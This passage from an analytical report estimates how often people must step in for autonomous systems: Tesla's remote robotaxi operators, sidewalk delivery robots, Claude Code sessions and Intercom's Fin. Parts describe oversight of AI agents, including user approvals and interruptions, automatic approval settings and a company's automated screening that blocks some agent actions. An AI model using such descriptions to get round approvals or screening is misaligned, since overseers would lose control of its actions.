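Seven months later Tesla began to remove the monitors. It started service without them in Dallas and Houston in April 2026 and in three Florida cities in July. In the San Francisco Bay Area it still puts a safety driver in every car.

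Taking the monitor out of the taxi reduces human work only when each person covers several cars. If a company puts the same employee in a second car that follows the taxi, it needs at least as many people as before. If the employee watches one taxi continuously from a desk, the staffing ratio is still one to one.

In a March 2026 letter to Senator Markey, Tesla wrote that its remote staff watch a queue of requests from cars and passengers, and connect to a car only when internal software assigns it to them. One team works in Austin, and a second team in Palo Alto, California, backs it up. Tesla also wrote that it had run a "fully autonomous" service in Austin since June 2025, although human monitors rode in every car for the first seven months.

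Tesla's remote staff have more control than their counterparts at Aurora or May Mobility, who can only advise. They can:

- Advise the car, or change its path or destination.
- Move it a short distance forward or backward at low speed.
- Lock or unlock the doors and restart the car's systems.
- Drive it remotely as a last resort. They can take over only at 2 mph or less, and the car limits them to 10 mph.

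Tesla said that remote driving lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for emergency workers or its own field staff. In its published reply, Tesla did not answer the questions about connection delay or about crashes in which remote help played a part. Senator Markey's office said Tesla's silence on how often remote staff intervene was especially concerning because they can drive the cars and because the company has a history of misleading consumers with names such as "Full Self-Driving".

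Tesla has not published a staffing ratio either, but the growth of its fleet makes it unlikely that a separate employee watches each taxi. For 1,000 taxis running around the clock, that would take about 4,200 employees working 40-hour weeks. In June 2026, when Tesla had about 20 taxis without monitors, it would have taken only 84, so outsiders could not have ruled it out.

### Crash reports as a substitute for an intervention rate

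The crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA are the nearest thing to an official record of Tesla's remote interventions. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported that in July 2026 Tesla filed one that it formally classified as a remote operator collision. 金融界's *特斯拉提交4份Robotaxi新事故报告，首次向美监管机构确认远程操作员* (2026), a summary on a Chinese finance site, describes the crash, which happened in Houston in May. A Model Y had stopped in a residential dead end and needed help to leave. The car went onto a grassy slope, and the remote operator trying to free it drove it into a tree stump at 2 mph. Nobody was hurt.

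*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 with a monitor in the car and 24 without. A remote operator was driving in five of the crashes, three of them after Tesla began removing monitors. In four of the five, the taxi had stopped or could not continue by itself. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 include no case of remote driving.

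Three remote-driving crashes in nearly two million miles without monitors show that Tesla uses remote driving as a fallback, but give little indication of how often. If one remote drive in 100 ended in a crash, Tesla's staff drove about 300 times, or once every 6,700 miles. At one crash per 1,000 remote drives, they drove about 3,000 times, or once every 670 miles. Neither figure would include advice or short commands, so a halving time for Tesla cannot be calculated.

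The same reports give a rough idea of safety. Twenty-four crashes in nearly two million miles is about one every 80,000 miles. In January 2026, when nearly all the cars had monitors, the news site Electrek estimated one every 55,000 miles. Removing the monitors did not visibly raise the crash rate, though better software may have offset the loss of a person who could press a stop button.

Tesla's mileage suggests that crashes have risen more slowly than miles for the taxis without monitors, although Motorhead argues that crashes have risen faster. These taxis had nine crashes through July, over about 460,000 miles if mileage grew steadily over the summer, and 15 more in August and September, over about 1.5 million miles. The rate fell from one crash every 51,000 miles to one every 100,000, but with so few crashes, the difference could be due to chance.

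Tesla's safety claims are harder to reconcile with its filings. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reported the company's claim in July. Tesla's robotaxis had already had several crashes without monitors by then, so the claim depends on what "notable" means. A later Tesla safety report, summarised in 财闻's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), gives zero injuries between January 22 and October 18, 2026. But in September a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and a passenger alleged that they had sought medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. Tesla reported the case to NHTSA as a minor injury with hospitalization. The company may have left it out of the safety report because the injury was only alleged.

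The Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, joined the Austin service on September 3. It had eight crashes in about two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Without separate mileage for the Cybercab, we cannot tell whether it crashes more often than the Model Y.

### How many cars run without a monitor

Tesla rarely publishes the size of its active fleet, so the available numbers measure different things. In June 2026, a Chinese business newspaper report, *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026), counted about 20 taxis running without a monitor and 42 registered in Texas, where Waymo had 577. In late August, *Tesla confirms Cybercab launch coming next week* (Lambert, 2026) put the fleet at about two dozen. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), a notice about a petition alleging that the taxis speed in school zones,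 estimates 1,000 vehicles. The remaining numbers in the table come from Texas vehicle records.

| Date | Cars | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 0 | About a dozen taxis, all with monitors |
| Early June 2026 | about 20 | In service without a monitor (刘) |
| Late August 2026 | about 24 | Taxi fleet (Lambert) |
| September 3, 2026 | about 420 | Registered in Texas |
| October 9, 2026 | about 1,000 | Estimated total of Tesla robotaxis (NHTSA) |
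| October 21, 2026 | 811 | Authorized for driverless use in Texas |
| November 10, 2026 | 1,302 | Registered in Texas |
| December 4, 2026 | 1,958 | Registered in Texas |

Registration permits a car to operate but does not show that it is carrying passengers, and independent counts can miss cars. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that Tesla's total rose from 380,000 unsupervised miles on July 22 to one million on September 3, or about 14,400 miles a day. To drive that far, the two dozen cars in the independent count would each have had to average 600 miles a day, or 25 mph around the clock with no stops for charging. At the 190 miles a day that Waymo's cars averaged in February, Tesla would have needed about 76 cars. Unless the mileage is wrong, the count missed most of the fleet, perhaps because it covered only Austin.

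Volunteers also supply some of the evidence on monitors. In August 2026, Bonk reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to have no monitors left. According to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026), the finding came from the founder of the website Robotaxi Tracker, who had told The Verge about two weeks of data. Volunteers can see whether someone is sitting in the car, so they are a reasonable source on that. But they choose when and where to look, and enthusiasts may ride more often in good conditions. They also cannot see the remote desk, so their data are a poor basis for an intervention rate.

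### Whether Tesla's approach spreads faster

Tesla argues that its approach will spread faster than Waymo's once it works. Its taxis use cameras instead of lidar, a laser sensor, and depend less on detailed maps, so each car costs less and a new city needs less preparation. Tesla also builds its own cars and hopes eventually to let customers' cars work as taxis. It had 1.7 million paying FSD users in December 2026, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). If the software became good enough, an update could turn more of those customers' cars into taxis in a day than Waymo has built in its history.

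Tesla's growth in the second half of 2026 supports this argument. Tesla reported 3.3 million unsupervised miles by October 21 and 10 million by early December, and the total doubled about once a month from July to December. Its Texas registrations doubled about every 33 days from June and passed Waymo's on November 10. Waymo's whole fleet grew by about half between February and November.

Tesla's robotaxi mileage grew quickly from a small base but remained well below Waymo's. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin during one week in October, while Waymo drove seven times as many miles as Tesla nationally. Over the next six weeks, Tesla averaged about 1.1 million miles a week, roughly a quarter of Waymo's weekly mileage in February. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put Waymo's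 lead in total miles at 200 million.

Tesla also missed its growth targets. According to 刘, Musk had planned to expand the fleet to 500 cars by the end of 2025. Texas registrations did not reach that number until September or October 2026, about nine months late. Some of the expansion covered only easy driving. In September, a Cybercab passenger's ten-minute trip in Austin took 70 minutes because the car could not use highways (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*).

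Musk had said a larger expansion would wait for version 15 of FSD, which Tesla began sending to North American customers on November 21. Tesla said it was 25 times better at handling important safety situations. If that meant one twenty-fifth as many interventions, it would be 4.6 halvings in one release, but Tesla has not defined those situations or published a starting rate. Most of the year's growth in registrations came before the release.

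Waymo calls the plan to develop driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit" (Lambert 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). The objection is plausible, because a system that fails once in several thousand miles can seem nearly finished while a driver is there to catch the failure. Musk's predictions from 2016 to 2023 fit that pattern. Tesla's removal of monitors in eight areas counts against the strongest version of the objection, that this path cannot lead to a driverless taxi, but it does not show that the software is ready for customers' cars, which would have to work far outside those areas.

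Tesla's executives disagree about when customers' cars will join the taxi fleet. In late October 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, the vice president in charge of AI, said they would join around the second quarter of 2027. On November 16, Musk wrote that Tesla "may start trials next month", according to Schock (2026), in *Tesla*. At the shareholder meeting on December 3, he gave no start date. Musk first promised such a service for 2020, so even a December trial would be about six years late.

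Customers' cars would also need someone to move them when they get stuck. At Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting, Musk said that Tesla's staff still do this remotely and that software to let owners do it is unfinished (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026). A Cybercab has no steering wheel, so its owner cannot get in and drive it away. Tesla could enrol a million cars with a software update faster than it could hire the remote staff to support them. At Waymo's February ratio of 43 cars per assistant, a million taxis would need about 23,000 people on duty at any time, and almost 100,000 on the payroll.

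## Delivery robots on pavements

Food delivery robots that travel on pavements also need people to free them when they get stuck, but they are far smaller and slower than Tesla's taxis. Unlike Tesla and Waymo, the South Korean delivery platform Baemin has published how much its interventions per delivery have fallen. Kiwibot, an earlier service in California, shows how much human work a delivery robot could involve.

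### Kiwibot's operators in Colombia

Kiwi Campus, a start-up founded in 2017, used small wheeled robots to bring meals to students in Berkeley. In *Kiwi Campus, a Colombian-Californian Startup, Is Rolling Out Autonomous Food Delivery*, Moss (2018) called the robots autonomous and said operators in Bogotá monitored them and solved any problems. But workers in Colombia sent each robot instructions every 5 to 10 seconds and earned $2 an hour, according to The Hustle's *Human-guided burrito bots raise questions about the future of robo-delivery*, which cites the San Francisco Chronicle.

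According to The Spoon's *Kiwi Expanding its Robot Delivery to Sacramento in September*, an operator monitored the route and set GPS waypoints, which the robot followed. Because the robot moved itself between waypoints, this was closer to remote assistance than to remote driving, but it took up as much of the operator's time as driving would have. At the robots' top speed of 1.5 mph, a mile takes 40 minutes, so an operator would have sent 240 to 480 instructions per mile, or one every 5 to 10 seconds.

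*Burrito Delivered by Bot, as Long as Students Don’t Trap It*, a news report copied by News Sniffer, describes a shift of five couriers in Berkeley who collected orders from restaurants and loaded them into robots more than 350 times a day. One courier also had to rescue a burrito after students trapped its robot behind a traffic barrier.

Operators cost Kiwi $2 an hour, so guiding a single robot for half an hour cost only $1, and the company had little reason to automate the work quickly. Kiwibot's *Are robots safe for pedestrians?* (June 2022) still described the driving system as "semi-autonomous", with remote and on-site support for each robot. The company has not said how often operators were sending instructions by then, so a halving time cannot be calculated.

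The business has continued under the name Robot.com. In June 2026 it released 10,000 hours of navigation data from its "R-kiwi" fleet and invited outsiders to train models on it (Betancourt, *Presenting the R-KNav Dataset and the FoMo Challenge*, 2026). Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026) reports that Robot.com has signed a seven-year agreement with the food service company Sodexo to expand robot delivery across campuses Sodexo manages.

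### Baemin's robots in Seoul

Baemin's owner, Woowa Brothers, began its commercial robot service in Seoul's Gangnam district in February 2025. The robots, called Dilly, carry orders from one of Baemin's own B Mart shops. The figures in the table come from *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026). *Baemin’s delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own* (Lim, 2026) gives the same numbers for the fleet, the distance and the operators.

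| | At launch, February 2025 | Reported in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 4 | more than 20 |
| Delivery radius | 1.5 km | about 2.5 km |
| Distance driven without intervention, per month | 56 km | more than 7,000 km |
| Interventions per delivery | starting level | about one-eighth of it |
| Robots per operator | 2 or 3 | more than 20 |

Interventions per delivery fell to one-eighth, which is three halvings, so they halved about every seven months. The halving time is 7.3 months if the fall took the whole 22 months from launch to the announcement, and 6.7 months if the comparison ends in October 2026, as some of Woowa's others do.

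Two measurements are too few for anyone outside the company to tell whether the decline was steady. Kim Byung-oh, who runs Woowa's robotics laboratory, said in August 2026 that the robots did about 99% of their driving alone and that the company was fighting to reduce the last 1% (전 (2026), in *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*). The December figure is 99.2%, but Kim's is too rounded to show whether the robots improved in between. The December figure may also be an average over many months, since 남 (2026), in *2돌 맞은 배민 배달로봇 자율주행 비율 99.2%...내년 문앞 배달 추진*, links it to the service's second year.

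The 99.2% figure is a share of distance, although the headline of Lee's article applies it to journeys. If a person steers the robot for 16 metres of every two-kilometre trip, the robot drives 99.2% of the distance alone but completes no journey without help. The figure also excludes any help a robot gets while standing still.

Critics have misread the figure too. According to the headline of Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, remote staff steer the robots through every crosswalk. But 16 metres of remote steering per trip is barely enough to cross one wide street, so staff cannot be steering the robots through every crosswalk on a route with several.

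### More interventions in total

The number of interventions probably rose more than tenfold even as the rate fell, because the robots made so many more deliveries. Woowa has not published the number of deliveries, but it can be estimated from the distance. The average distance per order grew by 17% between March 2025 and October 2026, so:

7,000 ÷ 56 = 125 times the distance

125 ÷ 1.17 = about 107 times the deliveries

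107 ÷ 8 = about 13 times the interventions

The 56 km is the weakest number in this estimate because it leaves out any distance the robots covered under human control in the launch month. If people controlled them for half of that month's total distance, deliveries grew by only about half as much as estimated, and interventions rose about sevenfold. If the robots drove at least three quarters of the distance alone, interventions rose more than tenfold.

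If 7,000 km is 99.2% of the monthly total, the 0.8% that still involves people is about 56 km. The robots drove about that far alone in the whole launch month.

### From watching to waiting for requests

With one operator for every two or three robots, the four robots in the launch month needed two people on duty. One person can now oversee the whole fleet, though it probably needs about 13 times as many interventions as it did then. The early operators must therefore have spent most of their time watching the robots.

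Woowa has since ended continuous watching, and its monitoring system now gives an operator a specific task only when a robot needs help. That change alone lets each operator cover more robots. If a robot needs three minutes of help an hour, an operator who has to watch every robot may manage only three, while one who waits for requests could cover ten and still be free half the time.

The staffing ratio also counts robots that are standing still. The fleet drives 7,000 km a month, or about 235 km a day. At an assumed 5 km/h, that is 47 hours of driving over a 14-hour working day, so an average of three or four robots are moving at any moment. More will be moving at busy times, but the average is not much higher than the two or three robots that one operator oversaw at launch.

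The new monitoring system may also have reduced the intervention rate. People who watch a robot continuously can step in when it doesn't need help, and an operator who sees only assigned tasks has fewer chances to do so. Lee reports that Woowa credits the system for its gains, so part of the eightfold fall may come from the change in how operators work.

Deliveries did not get slower as a result. The time from dispatch to pickup fell by 17% even though the distance per order rose by 17%, so the robots were probably not left waiting much longer for help. The latest Dilly contributed to the shorter times because it is lighter and faster, according to 전.

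The software has improved too. Woowa uses data from daily deliveries to update its maps with roadworks and other changes, and Kim says the company has gradually transferred decisions from people to the system. Coco Robotics' *Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy* describes methods under development for training robots on each remote intervention, so that they can later handle similar situations alone.

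### Apartment doors and a larger fleet

Baemin's results come from short trips around a single shop. Ma, He and colleagues (2026) write in *AURA*, a paper on sharing control between a person and an AI agent, that long trips through complex urban environments still rely heavily on continuous human operation. This is compatible with Baemin's figures, because a robot that stays within 2.5 km of its shop can use detailed maps and travels the same streets repeatedly.

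Customers also do part of the delivery, because they have to come down to the ground floor to collect their order. Kim says this puts some people off using the service. Baemin plans to start delivering to apartment doors in 2027. Its robots will then have to use elevators and get through shared entrances, which could raise the intervention rate even if the robots keep improving outdoors.

Kim expects the service to be profitable with 2,000 to 3,000 robots nationwide, and thinks robot delivery could become common in two to three years. At 20 robots per operator, that fleet would need 100 to 150 operators on duty. One operator can cover today's fleet, but a fleet of 2,000 would be about 100 times as large. For one operator to cover that, Woowa would have to cut the help each robot needs by a factor of 100, or 6.6 halvings. At seven months per halving, that would take almost four years, so if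 the fleet grows as fast as Kim hopes, Woowa will probably need more operators than it has now.

### Serve's relative figures

Serve Robotics, which was once part of Uber and delivers in American cities, publishes changes in its intervention rate but not the rate itself. According to Rojas, Serve announced in December 2026 that a new navigation model had cut interventions by remote supervisors by a third in its early rollout and raised the robots' speed by more than 50% in difficult, crowded places. The model replaces hand-coded navigation rules with a single system that learns from camera and lidar data. Serve bought Vayu Robotics in August 2025 to speed up its move to learned navigation (Serve Robotics, 2025).

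Serve's cut of one third is log2(3/2) ≈ 0.58 of a halving, or about four months of progress at Baemin's average pace. Serve's own halving time can't be calculated from this figure, because it compares two versions of the software and doesn't include how long the improvement took to develop.

The investment research firm Zacks reports that Serve's intervention rate fell by 25% between the first and second quarters of 2025. At that pace, the rate would halve every 7.2 months, almost the same as Baemin's. But one quarter is too short to establish a trend, and a company is more likely to publicise a good quarter than a bad one.

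The meaning of the one-third drop in interventions also depends on whether Serve counts them per hour, per mile or per delivery. In crowded places the robots now move 50% faster, so a one-third drop per hour would be a 56% drop per mile. A one-third drop per mile would leave the hourly rate unchanged, and supervisors there would be as busy as before.

Without a starting level, the cut could be from three interventions per delivery to two, or from three per 100 deliveries to two. BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery, not the robot* noted in July 2026 that Serve did not disclose how often its deliveries needed remote assistance. On an earnings call in late 2025, an analyst asked whether the Vayu purchase would improve the robots' average speed or the number of robots per person. Managers said it was too early to give numbers, according to StatementDog's transcript, *Serve Robotics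 Inc (SERV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

Serve had announced years earlier that its robots could complete some deliveries in approved areas without a remote operator or a person walking behind. Alliance of CEOs' *Serve Robotics' new autonomous sidewalk delivery robots don't require human assist* quotes the company as saying it wanted this because remote operators can guarantee safety only if the mobile network never fails. Serve still keeps trained operators available to step in for safety. A company's claim that some deliveries need no human help can be true even if many others still need it.

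### How the risks differ from a taxi's

A delivery robot's mistake can do much less harm than a taxi's. Muhlenberg College's *What is Kiwibot?* lists the robot's weight as about 45 pounds, its maximum load as 8 pounds and its top speed as 2 mph. At that speed, a fully loaded Kiwibot has a kinetic energy of about 10 joules. A two-tonne taxi at 30 mph has about 180,000 joules, or 18,000 times as much.

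The robot can also stop almost at once. *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (Streeter, 2026) says that Serve's robots brake at about half the acceleration of gravity, roughly as hard as cars and bicycles do. At that rate, a robot moving at a walking pace of 3 mph stops within about 18 centimetres, while a taxi at 30 mph needs about 18 metres.

Low speed also makes remote control easier. If the video reaches the operator one second late, the robot has moved 1.3 metres, while a taxi would have moved more than 13. Delivery companies can therefore rely on remote driving in situations where it would be dangerous for a taxi.

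A delivery robot that is unsure what to do can usually stop safely and wait for help. According to Streeter, a Serve robot that cannot continue flags the problem and a remote supervisor guides it. A stopped taxi may hold up a whole street, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut. A delivery company can therefore put robots on the pavement while they still need frequent help, and start collecting data from real use earlier than a taxi company could. This may be one reason Baemin's intervention rate fell so quickly.

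But a stopped robot can be a hazard in a crosswalk or block someone using a wheelchair. In Los Angeles, a Serve robot repeatedly got in the way of a man on a mobility scooter. Serve said nobody was controlling the robot remotely and blamed the system meant to make it yield. Rojas also describes a study of online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a stuck delivery robot. Passers-by who free a robot are acting as human fallback, but a company that counts only its operators' interventions will miss their help.

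Delivery companies have a stronger financial reason than taxi companies to reduce their need for human help. At the $30 an hour assumed earlier for taxi assistants, one minute of help costs 50 cents, which is a much larger share of a delivery fee of a few dollars than of a typical taxi fare.

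## Software agents in coding and customer service

A software agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for example by editing files, running programs or sending messages. A coding agent gets most of its help from the customer, whereas a stuck delivery robot is usually freed by an employee of the delivery company. Some of the most detailed evidence of how often people help an agent comes from the AI company Anthropic, which makes the model Claude and a coding agent called Claude Code. In customer service, the helpers are the support staff of the business that uses the agent. Intercom publishes the share of cases that its support agent, Fin, closes without them.

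### Where a person can step in

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to make an online shop accept a new payment card. The developer can take part at five points:

1. Setting the task: the developer describes what the shop should do, and perhaps how.
2. Approving actions: the agent asks for permission before it edits a file or runs a command. Claude Code does this by default, but users can switch on automatic approval.
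3. Interrupting: the developer sees the agent changing the wrong file and stops it.
4. Answering questions: the agent pauses to ask which of two designs the developer prefers.
5. Reviewing the result: the developer reads or tests the code before shoppers use it.

Stopping an agent to correct a mistake is clearly human fallback. Setting its task is not, just as telling a taxi where to go is not. Approvals are as hard to classify as they were at Julie Desk, where operators approved every reply but corrected only a fifth of them. Answering an agent's question is fallback if the agent should have worked out the answer itself, but not if only the developer can decide.

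### Anthropic's count of interventions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on two sources. Claude Code provides whole sessions, so the researchers could see when the agent started and stopped, and who stopped it. Anthropic's programming interface, which other businesses use to build their own agents, covers more kinds of work but shows only individual tool calls, such as one command or one message. The researchers sampled 998,481 of these calls but could not link them into sessions. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify the material, for example by how complex a task was and whether a person seemed to be involved.

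The figure closest to an intervention rate covers only Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. With four months between the two figures, the halving time is:

4 ÷ log2(5.4/3.3) = 4 ÷ 0.71 = 5.6 months

That is slightly faster than Baemin's seven months. Over the same period, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, so at least on those tasks, people were not just accepting more failures.

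As with Baemin's robots, two figures are too few to tell whether the decline was steady, and the time between them is uncertain. The halving time would be seven months if the figures came from the start of August and the end of December, and a little over four months if they came from the end of August and the start of December.

The amount of work in a session also varies. The August average of 5.4 interventions could have come from staff sessions split evenly between quick jobs with one intervention each and long jobs with 9.8. If quick jobs had then grown to 74% of sessions by December, the average would have dropped to 3.3 even though neither kind of job needed less help.

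Anthropic's staff are also unusual users because their company makes the tool and they can ask colleagues to fix whatever annoys them. They may also have stepped in less because they had come to trust the agent, not because the software had improved.

### Longer runs

Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median run lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests the drop was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February, and partly because people went back from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

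Data from other companies show the same pattern. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, reports a median of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes for Claude Code in spring 2026. One minute is the lowest value its method can produce, so the median is consistent with Anthropic's 45 seconds.

A long run can contain little work. In a small sample of the longest runs, jellyfishresearch found one agent that ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish, and another that only checked something every ten minutes. A faster model would also have shorter runs without needing more human help.

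jellyfishresearch classed 83% of the longest runs as having low supervision, meaning that a person was active for at most 30% of the time. Among the shortest 90% of runs, the share was 9%. Part of this difference is arithmetic. A developer who spends one minute typing takes up half of a two-minute run but about 1% of a 94-minute one.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

In the February study, people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of runs, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

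Experienced users approve fewer of an agent's steps than new users do, but they interrupt it almost twice as often. Whether they intervene less therefore depends on whether intervening means approving steps or interrupting the agent. Anthropic explains that a new user who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced one lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong.

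These figures compare users with different amounts of experience, so they do not show a trend over time. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The heaviest users are far from typical. The comparison covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day.

Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Some of this contact would remain even if the agent made no mistakes, so a count of all interventions would never reach zero. When Claude Code stopped, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and needed a password or other access in 12%. When users interrupted, they were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases,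 and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. But in about 19% of interruptions, the user had enough help already, wanted to do the next step personally or had changed the requirements.

Among the tool calls from other businesses' agents, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, probably because nobody can approve every step of a long job. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes saw a person where there was none, but it cannot see whether its customers check the finished work later. The sample also counts calls instead of jobs, so a job that takes 500 calls has 500 times the weight of a job that takes one.

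### The "deployment overhang"

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". One reason it gives is that the length of the longest runs grew smoothly. If that length depended only on the model's ability, it should have jumped with each new release.

Its other reason is a comparison with an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent model, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile run in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes.

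The comparison is weak, as Anthropic partly acknowledges, because the five hours are a person's working time and the 42 minutes are the agent's. An agent that did a five-hour job in 42 minutes would be using all of the ability that METR measured. A 50% success rate is also a good reason to keep checking the agent's work, especially when a mistake would reach paying customers.

The evidence on smooth growth is mixed too. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in spring 2026, jellyfishresearch saw the longest runs rise above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settle near 90 minutes, within the previous model's range. Users may have tested the new model's limits before returning to their usual habits, which would fit Anthropic's view that habits matter as well as ability.

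If the overhang is real, some of the fall from 5.4 to 3.3 could have come from staff catching up with what the model could already do. That kind of progress can be fast, but it ends once staff have caught up, and further declines would then have to come from better models.

### Who decides what in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The researchers had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude, rather than continue the count of interventions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of those about how to do it.

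A typical session had about four exchanges, and Claude took about ten actions per user instruction on average. The average was about five for novices and 12 for experts. Expertise here means knowledge of the subject, so an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert on that task without being a programmer.

The experts' sessions also went better. Anthropic counts a session as a "verified success" only if there is hard evidence, such as passing tests. About 15% of novice sessions met that standard, compared with 28–33% of sessions by users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Little human input can therefore be a sign of failure, because someone who gives up after one attempt intervenes less than someone who corrects the agent three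 times and gets a working program.

People may not keep making most of the planning decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in research sessions. Its choice matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

In the June study, sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of the total in seven months. This change in the mix of work could by itself shift an average per session. The study also excludes agents that run without a person in the conversation, which are the most likely to work unsupervised and which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity.

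### Agents in AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much of the company's own research AI performs. Soni (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Claude led 26% of AI research and development at Anthropic in August, up from 1% in March. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

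While Claude's share grew 26-fold in five months, the share of work it did not lead fell only from 99% to 74%, which corresponds to a halving time of about a year. Neither share is an intervention rate, because people also supervised the work that Claude led.

Some of the supervision must be automatic. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and that the company screens every action before it happens. In August there were more than a billion screening decisions, or almost 400 a second, far too many for people to make. The system blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. Soni does not say how many of those a person looked at.

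OpenAI publishes figures closer to an intervention rate. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and judge the results. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

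In November, OpenAI reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agents failed on 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). The 46% can't be compared with the September figure to establish a trend, because the November tasks were shorter and the other 54% appear to include outright failures, while the September figure covers only successes.

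Outsiders can check little of this. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes public evidence on the automation of AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

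### Fin's resolution rate

Customer service has a longer series of figures, from Intercom's agent Fin. Intercom counts a case as resolved when Fin handles the whole conversation without human involvement. Intercom's *Meet Fin 2* gave an average resolution rate of 51% at the launch of the agent's second version. An Intercom product page gave 54% by about April 2025, and Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) gave 67% in March 2026. The latest figure is 76%, Intercom's own claim as cited in a review by the software vendor Aissist.

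| Date | Resolved by Fin | Not resolved by Fin | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About April 2025 | 54% | 46% | Intercom |
| March 2026 | 67% | 33% | Intercom |
| About August 2026 | 76% | 24% | Aissist |

The unresolved share fell from 46% to 24% in about 16 months, a halving time of 17 months. The decline sped up, with a halving time of 23 months in the first interval and 11 months in the second.

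Some of this acceleration arises because the resolution rate rises by a steady amount, about one percentage point a month on Intercom's chart. At that pace, the unresolved share would take 23 months to fall from 46% to 23% but only another 11.5 months to halve again. If the same monthly gain continued from August 2026, the unresolved share would reach zero in August 2028. If the share instead halved every 17 months, 9% of cases would still be unresolved then. The second forecast seems safer, because the remaining cases are likely to be the hardest.

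Changes in who uses Fin could also have raised the average. Intercom reported more than 7,000 teams in March and more than 12,000 customers by August. If the earlier customers had stayed at 67%, the roughly 5,000 new ones would have needed to average about 89% to bring the overall average to 76%. New customers are therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase.

A high resolution rate can require human work that the rate doesn't include. Intercom's own support team has automated 81% of its cases. Intercom's *Transformation in action* describes giving staff regular time away from customers to find and fix gaps in the material that Fin uses. The company also created the job of conversation designer to improve the handover from Fin to a person. Like labelling video for Amazon's shops, this work is a continuing cost but not human fallback.

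### Whether a closed case is a solved one

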